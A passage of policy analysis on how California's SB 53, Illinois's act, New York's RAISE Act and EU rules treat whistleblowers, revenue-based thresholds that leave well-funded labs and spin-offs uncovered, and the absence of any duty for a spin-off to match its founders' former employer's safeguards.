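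SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a capabilities team who learned of a secret training run would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if they reported a suspected breach of SB 53, but not necessarily if they reported a dangerous project that broke no law. This is a serious weakness, because the people working on a hidden project are the most likely to know about it.

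SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's manager, or a colleague with both a safety role and the power to investigate. It does not mention outside assessors. This part of the law would therefore do little for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October if OpenAI fired them only for what they told METR. A developer that embeds evaluators could promise in its contracts to protect staff who speak to them, without waiting for the law to change.

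Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, though a spin-off with no revenue does not need one. Large developers must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on any investigation, and must share each report with officers and directors, except anyone it accuses, at least every quarter. OpenAI's directors might have learned of Microsoft's test in India sooner under such a rule.

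The Illinois act also protects whistleblowers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

### The gap for small, capable companies

Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but has no product, and investment does not count as revenue. Unless it has an affiliate with enough revenue, it would not count as a large frontier developer in any of the three states, however capable its models were. Nvidia's revenue would count only if its investment gave it control of the company. A company that earned $600 million in revenue in its first year would also avoid a large frontier developer's duties until the following January, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue.

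New York nearly closed this gap. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

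The spin-off in the example would almost certainly have met the old test. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 139 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $280 million.

There are reasonable arguments for using revenue. A company knows its revenue before the year begins, so it can tell which rules apply. A regulator can also check revenue more easily than a training run. Expensive duties could discourage newcomers from competing with the leading companies.

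But a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer has customers. The cost argument is also weak for anyone who trains at this scale. If writing and following a framework took ten employees, each costing $300,000 a year, the total would be $3 million, or about 1% of what the spin-off spent on compute for one run. An independent audit would add to this, but probably not enough to stop a company that had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

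Cost is a much better reason to exempt people who make small changes to existing models. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify models instead of developing their own, and that small modifications shouldn't bring all the duties. Few people who make forks could afford an auditor. The one-third rule protects them, but it also exempts fine-tuning that can remove a model's safeguards with little compute. A better rule would depend on what the modification did as well as how much compute it used.

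California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to keep the law's definitions up to date. It must consider whether "large frontier developer" covers companies that are "well-resourced", which describes a neolab with billions of dollars in the bank. The department could recommend counting money raised, or money spent on compute, as well as revenue. The legislature would still have to enact any change, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

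### Disclosure without a shared restraint

None of these laws makes a spin-off adopt the restraints of the developer its founders left. Suppose a developer refuses to release models that can find serious software flaws until it has tested a set of safeguards. Researchers then leave, train a similar model and release it after a brief internal review. The state laws require the new company to have a framework only if it is large, and even then it can choose different thresholds and safeguards. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether that framework was as strict as the original developer's.

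Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems. The final law instead relies mainly on publicity and on developers keeping promises they wrote themselves. This can still help, because customers, journalists and potential recruits can compare the published frameworks, and a company with a very weak one may have to explain why. It will have less effect on a spin-off whose founders left because they thought their former employer's rules were too strict and are willing to say so publicly.

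EU law goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks and letting the Commission intervene if they don't. If a spin-off and its founders' former employer both offer their models in Europe, they have the same basic duties, and the founders can't avoid them by resigning. The two companies may still reduce a risk in different ways, and the spin-off doesn't have to wait for a particular safeguard that the former employer considered essential.

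Character.AI would probably have fallen outside all three state laws if they had existed when it launched in 2022, because a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the prices assumed above, more than three times what it had raised. Frontier AI laws are also a poor tool for the alleged harm to individual teenagers, which would not have counted as a catastrophic risk.
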